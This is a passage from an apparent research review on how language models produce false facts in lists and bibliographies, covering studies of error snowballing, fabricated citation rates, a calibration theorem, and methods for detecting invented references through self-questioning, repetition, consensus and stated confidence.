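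The correlation between errors in adjacent facts was about 0.1, and correlations between facts further apart were close to zero. Zhao, Liu and colleagues call the effect weak, but the risk of an error is roughly twice as high right after another error. If 9.5% of facts are wrong overall, an error follows another error about 19% of the time and follows a correct fact about 9% of the time. Some of the increased risk may occur because one mistaken sentence often splits into several false facts, not because one error leads to another.

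In the other test, the researchers planted an error in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. One biography, for example, gave Harrison Ford's birth date as July 14, 1943, instead of July 13, 1942. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy across all the text after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

### When one error does lead to another

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes/no questions. Each asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and justified the answer afterwards. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT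 39.9%.

Wrong answers came with false justifications. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, although that product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT 67%. (These are hit rates without false alarm rates. Zhang and colleagues put only false claims to the models, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.)

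Committing to an answer early seems to cause many of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime-number questions wrong. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

Both results can hold, because the tasks differ in how much the later text depends on the earlier text. 9,677 is prime, so once a model has written that it isn't, any factorisation it gives will be false. A model that gets Harrison Ford's birth date wrong can still describe his films correctly. Entries in a list are more like the facts about Ford, since a model can invent the second reference and still give a real paper as the third. Within a single reference, the later details depend on the earlier ones as much as they do in the arithmetic.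 An invented title has no correct author, journal or year, so the model invents the rest of the entry too.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that errors also spread from claim to claim in ordinary prose, and more so in larger models. In the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a version with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely. In that larger model, 29% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. This difference of 0.2 is comparable to the 0.1 for GPT-4o, so the two studies differ more in what they call the effect than in how large they find it.

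Differences between topics could produce much of this factor. Chakrabarti tried to rule that out by keeping only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but such answers still vary in difficulty. Suppose that 10% of claims are wrong in half of the answers and 70% in the other half, and that no claim influences the next. A claim would still be wrong 62.5% of the time after a wrong claim and only 25% of the time after a correct one, a factor of 2.5.

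Chakrabarti also reports that the error rate rises within an answer, and that the relative rise is up to 39 times greater in larger models. In biographies by the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the rate rose from 13.8% at the start to about 45% at the end. The factor of 39 is partly a ceiling effect, because the 1.7-billion-weight model started with 90.1% of its claims wrong and its error rate could rise by at most a ninth. The rise doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones, because a model that runs out of facts it knows would also make more errors towards the end.

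An intervention in the same study provides better evidence. While one model wrote, a stronger model scored the candidate tokens, and the software lowered the probability of any token on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21–60% of the second errors. However, the stronger model's probabilities also reflect its knowledge, so some of the improvement may come from better facts.

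If errors do come in runs, the later ones may be harder to detect. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. It was 28–34% lower for an unsupported claim that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run.

### Lists of references

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. They checked the resulting 108,000 references against a bibliographic database and searched the web when the database check was inconclusive. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample.

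All nine models got a smaller share of titles right as the lists grew. The averages below weight each model equally:

| References requested | Correct titles | Correct titles per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.6 |
| 15 | 30.1% | 4.5 |

The models could still produce some correct references after the first five. Going from ten references to fifteen adds about one correct title and four wrong ones. The decline in accuracy varies a lot between models: one Qwen2.5 model fell from 45.8% to 40.2%, while a Qwen3 model fell from 57.1% to 32.5%.

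Chen and colleagues also found that the error rate jumps between the second and third reference and then levels off. If 72% of titles were right in the first two places and 27% in all later ones, the averages for lists of five and ten would match those in the table, and lists of fifteen would be 33% correct instead of 30%. Accuracy in the biographies also dropped quickly at first and then changed little. If models steadily ran out of papers they could recall, accuracy would decline more gradually, so perhaps each topic has a couple of very famous papers that models recall easily and many others that they recall about equally badly.

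Xu and colleagues requested 10, 20 or 30 references and found no consistent relation between list length and error rate. The two findings are compatible if most of the decline in accuracy happens in the first few places. With the same 72% and 27%, overall accuracy would be 36% for 10 references, 31% for 20 and 30% for 30. Differences that small are easy to miss when failure rates vary as widely between models as they did in that study.

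Other evidence connects accuracy to how well known a paper is. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which covers only computer science, reports that GPT-4.1's references are more accurate for papers with more citations, and that recall is almost word for word above about 1,000 citations.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M. Z. Naser audited ten commercial models in four fields. The real papers the models cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. When the models weren't prompted for references, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The invented entries in such tests therefore appear because the models were prompted for references.

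The share of references that failed Naser's check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the failed references were real, however. The matching was strict, and 58.3% of the rejected references narrowly missed the threshold. A web search found that 71 of 75 such near misses were real papers. Counting near misses as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%.

Naser also found a failure rate of 74.1% for prompts requesting "recent and influential" references and 55.0% for prompts requesting "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse on recent work. Both figures exceed the audit's overall rate of 41.7%, so they can't describe the full set of references, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions in training data, which fits the running-out explanation. They are also more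 likely to be missing from the databases used for checking.

### Lists with a fixed set of right answers

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested models from April 2026 or earlier on lists of other kinds of facts. Their 9,045 questions come from Wikipedia tables, and each has three to ten right answers. One question was which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. A model correctly listed *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*, left out *Kanarie*, and added *Wonderlus*, a real film that was nominated but didn't win.

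Scores are F1 values, which combine the share of listed entries that are right with the share of right answers that the model lists. GPT-5.4 scored highest without step-by-step reasoning, at 36.5 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7 with it. Omissions lower these scores as much as false entries do, so 36.5 doesn't mean that most entries were false.

Recall is the main obstacle. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the relevant Wikipedia page, the models' scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7. Step-by-step reasoning added only 3 to 9 points in the models tested with and without it.

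List length mattered little, with scores typically only one to three points higher on questions with three right answers than on questions with more. This is consistent with the results for references, because a longer list in ListQA means that more right answers exist, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for more entries on the same topic. Long lists seem to cause trouble mainly when the prompt requires more entries than the model can recall. ListQA's prompt may create some of that pressure too, because it states that every answer has at least three elements.

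### What a model writes when recall fails

When a model answers incorrectly, it often gives a name that is better known than the correct one. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed films, who performed songs, and where basketball players were born. They measured an entity's popularity by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it. The model's answer was more popular than the right one in about 40–70% of wrong answers, depending on the type of question.

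ChatGPT's tendency to name something more famous than the correct answer is clearest for birthplaces. When it was wrong, the cities it named had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct cities, and it named the same few cities repeatedly. For songs the medians were closer, at 39 and 31.5. For films, the directors ChatGPT named had a lower median than the correct ones, 5 compared with 21, so fame explains only some of the errors.

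Models also assign high probability to these wrong answers. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens, and wrong answers averaged 0.765. When ChatGPT named the wrong performer for a song, its confidence was higher if more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the song and that performer, with a correlation of 0.66. For birthplaces, the correlation was only 0.04. Each question had a single answer, but a list could contain the same kind of error, such as a famous researcher's name on somebody else's paper, and token probability alone might not reveal it.

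### Why accurate prediction can produce false facts

Running out explains when a model has to guess, but not why it was trained into guessing at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a good predictor of text has to generate some false facts even if its training data contain no errors. They make four assumptions:

1. Some facts are arbitrary. An example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. No rule reveals whether this is true, so all such statements that are missing from the training data look equally likely to be true, and equally likely to turn up in new text.
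2. False statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, because nobody ate most of the possible lunches.
3. The training documents are independent samples of text. Each contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true.
4. The model is calibrated as a predictor of text. If it generates certain statements with a given probability, those statements on average occur in natural text with the same probability.

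Some facts in new text will be absent from the training data. By the Good–Turing estimate, their share roughly equals the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. You can see why by removing one training document at random and treating it as new text. Its fact is missing from the remaining documents only if it appeared once.

Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text are absent from the model's training data. To be calibrated, the model must give statements it hasn't been trained on a total probability of about 20%, matching how often such facts appear. But almost all of these statements are false, and the model can't distinguish them from the true ones, so nearly the whole 20% goes to falsehoods.

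The exact result holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over possible worlds and training sets:

$$\text{false share}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once, $\text{Mis}$ measures departure from calibration, $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements, and $n$ is the number of training documents. If half of a million documents each contain a fact that appears once, and there are a billion false statements for every true one, then with $\delta=0.01$ at least 49% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements of this kind are false.

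*Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about how often unseen statements turn up, the correction terms grow with the size of the training set, and the bound no longer rules anything out once the set is large enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to models that respond to prompts, which the original proof does not cover.

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains invented references. Few titles should appear only once in training data, because most papers are listed repeatedly in other papers' references, on CVs and on index pages. Very recent papers may be an exception. For the rest, they suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles. They also stress that false output isn't inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though with some loss of calibration.

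This calibration compares how often a model writes a statement with how often people write it, so it also differs from the calibration of item-level confidence, which concerns whether a statement already written is true.

A model can be calibrated in both ways at once. In the lunch example, 20% of its statements would be about lunches absent from the training data, and nearly all of those would be false. An ideal model could still attach a confidence near 1 to every lunch in its training data and near 0 to every other lunch. It would generate false statements at the rate the theorem requires and flag almost all of them. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that their theory is consistent with evidence that models can recognise their own inventions. This is difficult for real models because they keep only an imperfect record of their training data.

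### Position as a baseline

For lists of references, as with biographies, a score based only on position would do better than chance. Chen and colleagues' averages fit rates of 72% correct in the first two places and 27% afterwards. At those rates, if errors are otherwise independent, scoring the first two entries 1 and the rest 0 would give a within-answer AUROC of 0.76 in lists of five and 0.67 in lists of ten, with every pair weighted equally. A confidence score that reaches 0.67 on ten-entry lists may therefore provide no information beyond the order of the entries.

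Position probably helps predict which entries are real because models tend to put well-known papers first. A good confidence score will also reflect how well known a paper is, so some correlation with position is acceptable, but the score should predict clearly better than position does. A stricter test compares only entries from third place onwards, where the error rate barely changes with position, so a score has to draw on something else to identify the real entries.

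## Questioning the model about items it has already listed

Position in a list helps predict which references are real, but predictions based on position ignore the references themselves. A more direct test is to ask the model whether each listed work exists, or who wrote it. If its answers differ between real and invented entries, the model has information about them that its list didn't show.

### The 2023 reference study

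Agrawal and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on six models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. The procedure had four steps:

1. They drew 200 topics at random from the 543 in a standard classification of computer science, and asked each model for five existing titles on each topic. This gave 1,000 titles per model.
2. They searched the web for each title in quotation marks. A title with no results counted as invented.
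3. They asked the model ten times whether the title exists. These are direct queries, and the score is the share of answers that contain "yes".
4. They asked the model three times who wrote the work, each time in a new session. These are indirect queries, and the score measures how well the three answers agree.

GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and the older GPT-3 73.6%. Meta's Llama 2 models invented 68.3% (7 billion weights), 76.7% (13 billion) and 66.2% (70 billion).

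The direct query had three versions. The first asked only whether the reference exists. The second added that a language model had produced it, because chat models can favour one answer when a question has no context. The third also showed the model other references for comparison.

The indirect query borrows from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them open questions. A model that has learned who wrote a book should give the same names each time, whereas a model that has to guess will probably guess differently. If $o_{ij}$ is the overlap between the author lists in answers $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1, the score is

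$$s=\frac{o_{12}+o_{13}+o_{23}}{3}$$

The model itself estimates each overlap because simple text matching was inaccurate for names. An answer that doesn't list authors, such as a statement that the model can't find the work, counts as no overlap.

One of the titles was *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey*. When asked directly whether the paper exists, the model said it does. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. Rao and Yehudayoff did write a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, without "A Survey". The two answers to the indirect query have no name in common, which casts doubt on a title that the model confirmed when asked directly.

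### How well the queries worked

For GPT-4, the simplest direct query (AUROC 0.887) and the indirect query (0.878) performed about equally well. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect query beat all three direct ones. Neither method was effective for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models, and results were worst for the smallest. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model.

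Agrawal and colleagues also published the indirect scores of 60 randomly chosen GPT-4 titles, half of them labelled real and half invented. Of the invented titles, 26 scored 0, compared with 2 of the real ones. Flagging every title that scored 0 would therefore catch 87% of the invented titles and wrongly flag 7% of the real ones. If the same proportions held for all 1,000 titles, dropping the flagged ones would leave 56% of the titles and cut the invented share from 47% to 11%. In the matching sample for ChatGPT, 23 of the 30 invented titles scored 0, but so did 8 of the 30 real ones.

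These results pool titles from 200 lists. A list of five contains at most six pairs of one real and one invented title, so at most 1,200 of GPT-4's roughly 249,000 pairs come from the same list. An AUROC of 0.88 therefore shows that GPT-4's answers separate real titles from invented ones across computer science. It doesn't show how well they separate the five titles in one list, which share a topic, so differences in how well the model covers each topic can't help.

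### Where the author question fails

An invented title can pass if it resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. For the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, two of the three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. If the third answer had no name in common with them, only one of the three pairs of answers matches, and the score is 0.33.

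The answers in these cases are consistent because the title suggests a likely author. Their agreement shows that the model associates the title with certain names, possibly because of a similar book. A question about a detail that differs between the real book and the blend might be a better test, but an invented title has no such detail to check the answer against.

Some of these apparent failures come from how the titles were labeled. The only title labeled as invented in the GPT-4 sample that had a perfect score was *Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach*. A 2014 textbook by Kurt Sandkuhl and three co-authors has the same title, except that it ends in "Method". GPT-4 had recalled a real book with one wrong word, so the item is erroneous rather than fabricated, and one would expect GPT-4 to name its authors consistently.

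The opposite failure occurs when the model has learned a title but not its authors. *Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review* is a real paper, but it scored 0.08 because GPT-4's answers about its authors hardly overlapped. *High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing*, also real, scored 0. A filter based on author agreement would delete both. Agrawal and colleagues consider losing a real reference less harmful to a reader than citing an invented one.

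More recent models still have this weakness. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models 69 passages from biomedical papers, each with one reference removed, and asked them to supply it without web search. About 7,500 answers named a real paper, gave a working identifier for it and listed individual authors, but only 51.7% of those had the right author list. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest. Author lists were right in 78.7% of such references from Claude Opus 4.6 but only 28.7% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two models found real papers equally often.

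If a model gets only the first of a paper's four authors right and invents three new names each time, two answers share one name in four. The paper then scores about 0.25, even though the first author is correct in both answers. Asking for the first author alone would avoid this problem, but it would also make chance agreement more likely, because the model would have to repeat only one plausible surname.

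### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) turns such questions into a procedure for correcting a list. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions, and writes a revised answer. In one example, the task is to name politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When the model then answers where each was born, it gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, and the revised list leaves both out.

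The checks work better when the model can't see its draft while answering them. A draft that places Clinton's birth in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three arrangements using Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. The figures below are the share of listed names that were right:

| Arrangement | People of a given profession born in a given city | Members of a Wikipedia category |
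|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Questions and answers written together, with the draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Questions answered together, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Each question answered in a separate prompt, without the draft | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Hiding the draft helped on both tasks. Separating the questions from each other made no consistent difference. Small gaps in the table are weak evidence because each task had only about 55 questions.

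The revised lists were more accurate mainly because they were shorter. On the birthplace task, the best arrangement cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. About a third of the right names were lost, from roughly 33 to 21 over all 56 questions, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small. Even after checking, almost two thirds of the names were wrong.

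Biographies lost less correct information. With an extra step in which the model compared each answer with the draft, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had about 8.8 supported facts, down from about 9.3, and roughly half as many unsupported ones.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names in the birthplace lists were right, but that the model answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. The percentages measure different things, since a name is right only if the person fits the request, whereas the model can correctly answer a question about Clinton's birthplace even though she doesn't belong in the list. Still, the gap shows that many wrong entries contradict the same model's answers to separate questions about them. Zhang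 and colleagues' result on false factorisations, which GPT-4 mostly rejected in a new conversation, follows the same pattern.

Open questions also did slightly better than yes/no questions. On the category task, with each question in its own prompt, the share of correct names was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement put to it as a yes/no question, whether or not it was true. GPT-4 did equally well with both kinds of question about references, so this bias probably depends on the model and the wording.

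### Agreement across repeated lists

Another method repeats the original request several times and counts how often each entry comes back, without asking the model about the entries themselves. This makes sense for a question with one right answer, because a model that has learned the answer should keep giving it. But a true entry can be missing from a list because other true entries took its place.

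Suppose a topic has 20 true members, the model has learned them all equally well, and each list names five. Each member then appears in 5/20, or 25%, of the lists. Suppose the model also invents one stereotyped entry, such as "A Survey of" followed by the topic, in 40% of the lists. The invented entry then recurs more often than any true member.

The same numbers show what happens to a reader who has one list and requests two more. The chance that an entry from the first list returns in at least one of the others is

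$$1-(1-0.25)^2=44\%\ \text{for a true member},\qquad 1-(1-0.4)^2=64\%\ \text{for the invention}.$$

More repetitions wouldn't help, since they would only make the 25% and 40% estimates more precise. Longer lists would raise the figure for true members, and a list of 20 could include them all. But longer lists also lead models to list more than they can recall, and the share of real references falls.

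Asking the model for the list again mixes up whether it has learned an entry with how often it happens to choose that entry. An indirect query such as "Who wrote this book?" avoids this problem because it has one right answer, however many other books the model could have listed. Disagreement between the model's answers is therefore a sign of guessing.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the effect of having several right answers. They illustrate it with two questions about headache medicine. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of 20 answers are acetaminophen, giving an agreement score of 0.9. The second asks for any over-the-counter headache drug. Again 18 of 20 answers are right, but 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so the agreement score falls to 0.3.

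Their test set has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, such as requests to name one person who won a certain award within a range of years. A wider range includes more winners without changing the type of question. In the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one right answer to 61.7% with six, while average confidence based on agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. This fall was nearly three times as large as in the version with 8 billion weights, probably because the larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates between them.

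When Wang and colleagues mixed questions with different numbers of right answers, agreement still ranked answers better than asking the model to judge them. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 to 0.753, while that of repeated true/false judgements, which are much like direct queries, fell from 0.681 to 0.635. Having several right answers therefore damages calibration more than ranking, at least when the model names only one answer at a time.

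To fix this, they add up the probabilities of all the different answers the model gives, which raises the AUROC on mixed questions to 0.767. However, this method produces only one score per question, so every entry in a list would get the same score and the within-answer AUROC would be 0.5.

### Repetition and consensus as filters

Real references do recur more often than invented ones in practice. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser sent each request to each model three times. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6% matched a real publication. Of those that it gave at least twice, 88.9% did. Agreement between models was an even stronger sign:

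| Filter | Share of references that match a real publication |
|---|---|
| Same model, one of three repetitions | 28.6% |
| Same model, two or three repetitions | 88.9% |
| One of ten models | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

Stereotyped inventions like those in the example above must therefore be fairly rare among references. A made-up title has many possible wordings, and a model seldom produces the same one twice. Both filters mainly benefit famous papers, since models list them again and again.

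The filters discard many real references too. Naser doesn't give their coverage, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Let $f$ be the share of references that recur within a model. The two match rates should average out to the overall rate of 58.3%:

$$0.286\,(1-f)+0.889\,f=0.583$$

This gives $f\approx0.49$, so the repetition filter keeps about half of the references. The half it drops contains about a quarter of all the real ones.

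The loss is probably larger when models answer from memory. Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to pick five. References copied from such a list are nearly always real, but the published match rates don't separate these prompts from the others. When the models had to recall references, 55–74% of the references failed the check, which leaves fewer real ones to recur. The supplied lists may also inflate the consensus figures, because ten models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree.

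The overlap between models indicates roughly how many titles a consensus check would discard. Most pairs of models had a Jaccard index, the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles across the two lists, between 0.15 and 0.25. If both lists are equally long, a Jaccard index of $J$ means that the models share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their titles, which is 26–40%. Keeping only the titles that one particular second model also gives would therefore discard 60–74% of the list. Accepting a match from any of several models would discard fewer titles, while requiring three models to agree would discard more.

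Models aren't independent of one another, either. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two OpenAI models of the same generation, had a Jaccard index of 0.54. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text. If 16 published papers cite *AugMix* under the same wrong title, several models could repeat that title, which would then pass the consensus filter.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, including the number of authors, the year and whether "et al." appears. Its AUROC was 0.834 on models it hadn't been trained on. This is a useful baseline for complete references because it doesn't require questioning the model. Agrawal and colleagues' titles came without authors or years, so fewer such clues could contribute to their 0.88.

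### Newer tests of models as judges

Most tests since 2025 have asked models to judge statements or references that weren't part of their own answers. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, came closer than most to testing models on their own answers. They had models rewrite 26,803 true sentences, first as a true paraphrase and then as a false sentence with one key word changed, such as one in which the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey is Irish. The same model then judged each sentence without search.

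| Model | Hit rate, immediate answer | Hit rate, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 52.4% | 68.5% |

Reasoning helps because the model first writes down what it can recall about the subject and can then compare the sentence with that. But reasoning also made GPT-3.5 flag more true sentences as false. The published figures imply that this false alarm rate rose from about 4% to 11%. The hit rate was above 80% for some facts about geography and companies but below 40% for some about people and entertainment, and it was higher for well-known subjects.

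The models wrote these errors on request, and such errors may differ from those that models make unprompted. Kadotani and colleagues tested this by hiding the changed word and having the model fill the gap. The model chose the same false word 3.17% of the time, more than the 0.775% expected from a random choice, but it nearly always chose a different word. An error in a model's own list was probable enough for the model to generate, so it may be harder for the same model to reject.

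Xu and colleagues had earlier found that 13 models averaged only 38% accuracy on references from other people's papers. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *CiteAudit*. One set contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 that the researchers made false by altering the title, the authors or details such as the year. The other contains 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual papers. A real paper with a wrong author counts as fake in both sets, so the test covers errors as well as fabrications.

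| Model | Altered references: hit rate | False alarm rate | References from papers: hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.6% | 38.2% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 26.2% | 20.3% | 26.2% |

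Taken at face value, the best commercial models catch about three quarters of the faulty references in real papers, but also raise many false alarms. Because most references are correct, even Gemini 3 Pro's flags were right only 46% of the time.

But there are reasons to doubt the numbers. For four of the six models, the false alarm rates in the two sets differ by at most 0.04 percentage points, whereas two independent samples of this size would usually differ by about a point. Yuan and colleagues also write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising real references in the first set, although by their own count it rejected 94% of them.

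It's also unclear whether the models were judging from memory. Yuan and colleagues explicitly told some of them to search, using their web interfaces, but the models didn't do so reliably. The researchers also couldn't trace where the evidence behind a verdict came from. Their own system looks up each reference on the web and in Google Scholar, so its results don't show what a model can tell from memory. It caught all 467 faulty references and wrongly flagged 100 correct ones.

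A later benchmark, *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), labels which part of a reference is wrong instead of giving a single verdict. It includes 807 references from 647 papers that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, rejected without review because they contained fabricated references. These entries also come from other people's papers, so they can't show whether a model recognises references it invented itself.

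For a model, judging someone else's references is a different task from judging its own. It may reject a real paper in someone else's list because it never learned about it. Most of the real papers in its own list are ones it has learned, so they should be easier to confirm. But its invented papers are harder to reject because they are built from its own associations, as with Hillier and Lieberman. The 2023 study therefore remains the closest test of the original question, although the models it tested are long out of date.

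Some recent models decline to give a reference, which might reflect a judgement of the same kind. In Topaz and colleagues' test of 26 models, the share of requests that a model answered with an invented reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, and it was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and 13.0% of its references were invented. The two models may differ in what they have learned, so this comparison can't show whether Opus 4.8 declined the right requests. Researchers would have to make it answer those requests and count the invented references.

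## Confidence stated alongside each item

Instead of answering questions about its entries afterwards, a model can attach a number to each entry as it writes the list. For example, a prompt might ask for computer science references, each followed by the probability that it exists. A made-up reply could look like this:

1. *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice*. Confidence: 0.95
2. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*. Confidence: 0.9
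3. *Program Semantics, Higher-Order Types, and Step Counting*. Confidence: 0.4

The first two titles are real and GPT-4 invented the third, so these scores would rank the entries correctly. For a request $x$ and an item $c_i$ with truth value $z_i$, the stated confidence $p_i$ should satisfy

$$p_i\approx\Pr(z_i=1\mid x,c_i)$$

The model generates a stated confidence such as "0.4" token by token, as it does the title, so the number may not reflect how the model arrived at the title.

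Stated confidence differs from the probability of the item's own tokens, which can be low even for a real paper.

A later self-check also differs because the model judges an item that is already written. In the usual version, called P(True), researchers ask the model whether a claim is true and record the probability of the token "True". Meyer and colleagues couldn't see token probabilities, so their P(True) is also a number the model states, but in a second reply instead of alongside the answer.

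### Two results that seem to conflict

Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions and had them state their confidence in the same reply as the answer. On the 99 questions with corrected labels, DeepSeek made 9 errors and Sonnet made 8. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. A later self-check did about as well (0.920 and 0.959), while agreement with three repeated answers did much worse (0.765 and 0.790). DeepSeek repeated four of its errors in all three repetitions, and Sonnet repeated two.

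These figures depend on very few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine errors appears in a ninth of the pairs used to calculate its AUROC, so a single confident mistake could lower the AUROC by up to 0.11. In the biographies, the AUROC was 0.884. Confidence averaged 0.919 for supported claims and 0.830 for the five contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.9.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four small open models how confident they were in their answers. The AUROCs were between 0.28 and 0.36, which means the models tended to be more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. They conclude that models are most confident when they fabricate.

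| | Meyer and colleagues | Mason and Anand |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | OLMo-3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B |
| Questions | Trivia with known answers; short biographies | 100 factual questions; 100 about invented, private or future matters |
| Groups compared | Correct and incorrect answers | Answerable and unanswerable questions |
| Elicitation | A number in the same reply as the answer | A question about the answer; full prompt not published |
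| AUROC | 0.94–0.96 (trivia), 0.88 (biographies) | 0.28–0.36 |

Much of the conflict may come from which groups were compared. Mason and Anand's introduction describes a comparison between correct answers and fabrications, but the only AUROC calculation in their methods compares answerable with unanswerable questions. A model asked about a made-up syndrome can correctly reply, with high confidence, that no such syndrome exists. That reply belongs to the unanswerable group, so its high confidence lowers the AUROC even though it contains no fabrication.

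Such replies must have been common. Mason and Anand count declining an unanswerable question as correct, and 75.8% of their 800 responses, or about 606, were correct. Even if all 400 factual answers were right, the models declined at least 206 of the 400 unanswerable questions. If 85% of the factual answers were right, they declined 266, or about two thirds. In that case, suppose confidence was highest for refusals, lower for factual answers and lowest for fabrications. Factual answers would outrank only the fabrications, the remaining third of the unanswerable group. The AUROC would be 0.335, within the reported range, even though confidence would perfectly separate factual answers from fabrications.

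This is only a possibility, because Mason and Anand say that confidence was high on the fabrications. A breakdown of the self-reports would settle it, but they don't publish one. They are also inconsistent about entropy, a related signal. They write in the main text that fabricated text has low entropy, but in a figure caption that plausible fabrications have high entropy.

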